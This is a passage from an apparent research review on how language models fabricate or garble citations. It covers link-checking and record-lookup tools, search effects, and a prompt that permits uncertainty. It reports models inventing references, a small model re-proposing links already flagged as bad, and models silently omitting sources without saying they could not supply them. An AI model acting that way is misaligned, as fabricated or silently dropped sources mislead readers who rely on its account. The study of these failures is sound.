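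The final figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini are probably too low. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links and 0.5% of Gemini's were dead and never archived, and those links should be included in the totals above. Both models still improved a great deal. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked the check. When the researchers opened a sample of these in an ordinary browser, 89% were live or blocked but accessible.

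A checking tool isn't enough if the model doesn't act on its results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction. In the end, 7.5% of its final links were still bad.

The models also gave fewer links in the correction test. GPT-5.1's average fell from 46 links per question in the main test to 11 with the tool, and Claude's fell from 28 to 18. The two tests used different samples and instructions, so the tool may not be the only reason. But a user who wanted a wide range of sources might not find the shorter, checked list more useful.

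### Wrong details after a search

Models with web search also make mistakes in references to real works. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, about half of the entries contained an error, even though the models used web search for 97.4% of all entries.

| Model | Most-cited papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025 and 2026 | Sources per entry (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
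| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% | 8 |

The middle columns show the share of details, such as the year or DOI, that each model got right. If the models had just copied what they found, accuracy should have varied much less with a paper's fame. Gemini consulted the fewest sources and did by far the best on recent papers, so more searching doesn't necessarily help. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% for the most-cited papers to 41.4% for recent ones. The developers' software doesn't show whether a model copied a detail from a page or wrote it from memory after searching.

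The researchers tested a correction method here as well. Their tool, clibib, takes a DOI, a web address or a title and returns the publisher's record through a service called the Zotero Translation Server. They used it in two arrangements:

- **The model looks up the record while writing.** GPT-5 and Claude together improved from 80.9% to 85.3% of details correct. But 4.8% of the details that they had previously got right were now wrong.
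- **Ordinary software looks up the record afterwards.** The model then compares its entry with the record and copies over the record's details. All three models together improved from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the correct details became wrong.

The researchers conclude that separating the search from the revision works better, but the comparison isn't quite fair. In the second arrangement, the software appears to have used the web address or DOI from the benchmark's own record of each paper, whereas in the first the model had to find one. A user who has only the model's reference would also have to find one.

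The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The researchers used clibib to build much of the answer key, so an entry copied from the same service was likely to match it. Copying from a publisher's record is still a sensible way to avoid wrong details, but a typical user would probably gain less than these figures indicate.

### Why *GhostCite* found no benefit

*GhostCite* seems to contradict the other studies. Averaged over its 13 models, the share of invalid references was 52.7% without search and 54.8% with it.

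| Model | Search off | Search and step-by-step reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 (21B) | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| The other nine | 14.7% to 95.3% | Changed by less than one point each |

The researchers take this as a sign that hallucination is a basic limit of the models' bibliographic knowledge. But a model that can look up papers doesn't have to rely on what it remembers. If the nine models had really searched and used what they found, at least some of their results should have changed noticeably. Phi-4's result barely changed, from 87.47% to 87.48%.

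A likelier explanation is that many of the models didn't search, or searched and ignored the results. The researchers reached all 13 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different developers. They caution that their results reflect the search switches available there, not each developer's full search system. Turning on a switch doesn't guarantee that a model searches.

The researchers switched on step-by-step reasoning along with search, which makes the larger changes hard to interpret. GPT-5's rate may have risen because of search, reasoning or the combination, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of search. The same problem affects *GhostCite*'s test of whether models can recognise invalid references, which used the same settings.

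### Permission to cite nothing

A user can also reduce the pressure to supply sources without giving the model new information. In one of four prompts, Naboulsi told the model to say so plainly if it wasn't certain a source existed, and added that "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation".

With this prompt, the share of answers with any references fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, and the number of references fell from 9,414 to 4,950. The share of answers containing a fabrication fell more sharply.

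| Questions about | Neutral prompt | Permission to be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Obscure works | 29.4% | 8.2% |
| Nonexistent works | 55.0% | 13.9% |

These are plain counts that include the base models. For post-trained models alone, Naboulsi's regression coefficients imply a similar pattern, with falls from 14% to 10% for well-known works, from 31% to 5% for obscure ones and from 66% to 15% for nonexistent ones. The exact sizes are uncertain because the effect varied a great deal between models and this was the prompt where Naboulsi found a possible sign that drift in the checking model had affected the results.

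With permission to be uncertain, the models cited less often, and the answers that did cite something were less likely to contain a fabrication. Across all the questions, the share of answers with a fabrication fell from about 34% under the neutral prompt to 11%. Among answers that cited anything, it fell from about 49% to 35%. Shorter reference lists can't explain this second drop, because these answers contained slightly more references on average than those under the neutral prompt.

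The models were therefore more likely to drop bad references than good ones. They may have been responding to something like uncertainty about particular works, or may have stopped citing on the kinds of question where they usually fail. Either behaviour would help someone asking for sources, but neither would show that a model can recognise each invented reference.

Yet Naboulsi reports that outright abstention stayed close to zero. The paper gives an abstention rate of 41.2%, but that figure matches the share of answers with no citations across all four prompts. Most of the models evidently answered the question and left out the references, with no note that they couldn't supply any.

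The prompt made that easy because it didn't ask for sources, so an answer without any didn't need to explain their absence. Naboulsi suggests another reason, that the models were fairly small and the permission was a single line. Naboulsi cites a study by Ren and colleagues in which leading 2026 models worked on hard science problems. Under more elaborate prompts that let them give up, their abstention rate rose from 0% to 27.3%.

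Fan and colleagues also found that leading models declined short factual questions much more often than open-ended ones. The models were more likely to decline questions about invented papers and artworks than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves just enough trace in the training data for a guess to have some chance of being right.

Naboulsi compared permission to be uncertain with a neutral prompt, but didn't combine that permission with a request for citations. The citation prompt produced far more fabrication than the neutral one. People who want references normally ask for them, so the most useful test would be to request two sources while explicitly allowing fewer or none.

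### What declining costs

When a model withholds references, readers don't have to check the invented ones and aren't misled by them, but they have to find the real ones some other way. Naboulsi doesn't report how many real references each prompt produced, but the published shares give a rough breakdown per 100 answers.

| Answers | Neutral prompt | Permission to be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No references | 32 | 68 |
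| References, none found to be fabricated | 34 | 21 |
| At least one fabricated reference | 34 | 11 |

The prompt removed 23 answers that contained a fabrication, but also 13 whose references seemed sound. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the reader does next.

Suppose a reader spends five minutes checking each answer that has references and discards any answer that contains a fabrication. When an answer supplies no usable reference, the reader spends ten minutes finding one. Under the neutral prompt, the reader checks 68 answers and finds sources for 66, which takes 1,000 minutes. With permission to be uncertain, the reader checks 32 and finds sources for 79, which takes 950 minutes. If finding a source takes 20 minutes instead of ten, the neutral prompt takes less time, at 1,660 minutes compared with 1,740.

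The case for declining is much stronger when someone doesn't check references, because a fabricated one may end up in a court filing or a published paper. AA-Omniscience's scoring rule reflects the same judgement, since it doesn't penalise models for declining.

The example probably overstates the prompt's benefit, because a third of Naboulsi's questions concerned works that don't exist. Declining to cite is the right response to those questions, and searching wouldn't help, but most people ask about real subjects. For well-known works, permission to be uncertain lowered the share of answers with a fabrication by only about five percentage points, and a model that stopped citing on many of those questions would mostly be withholding references the reader could have used.
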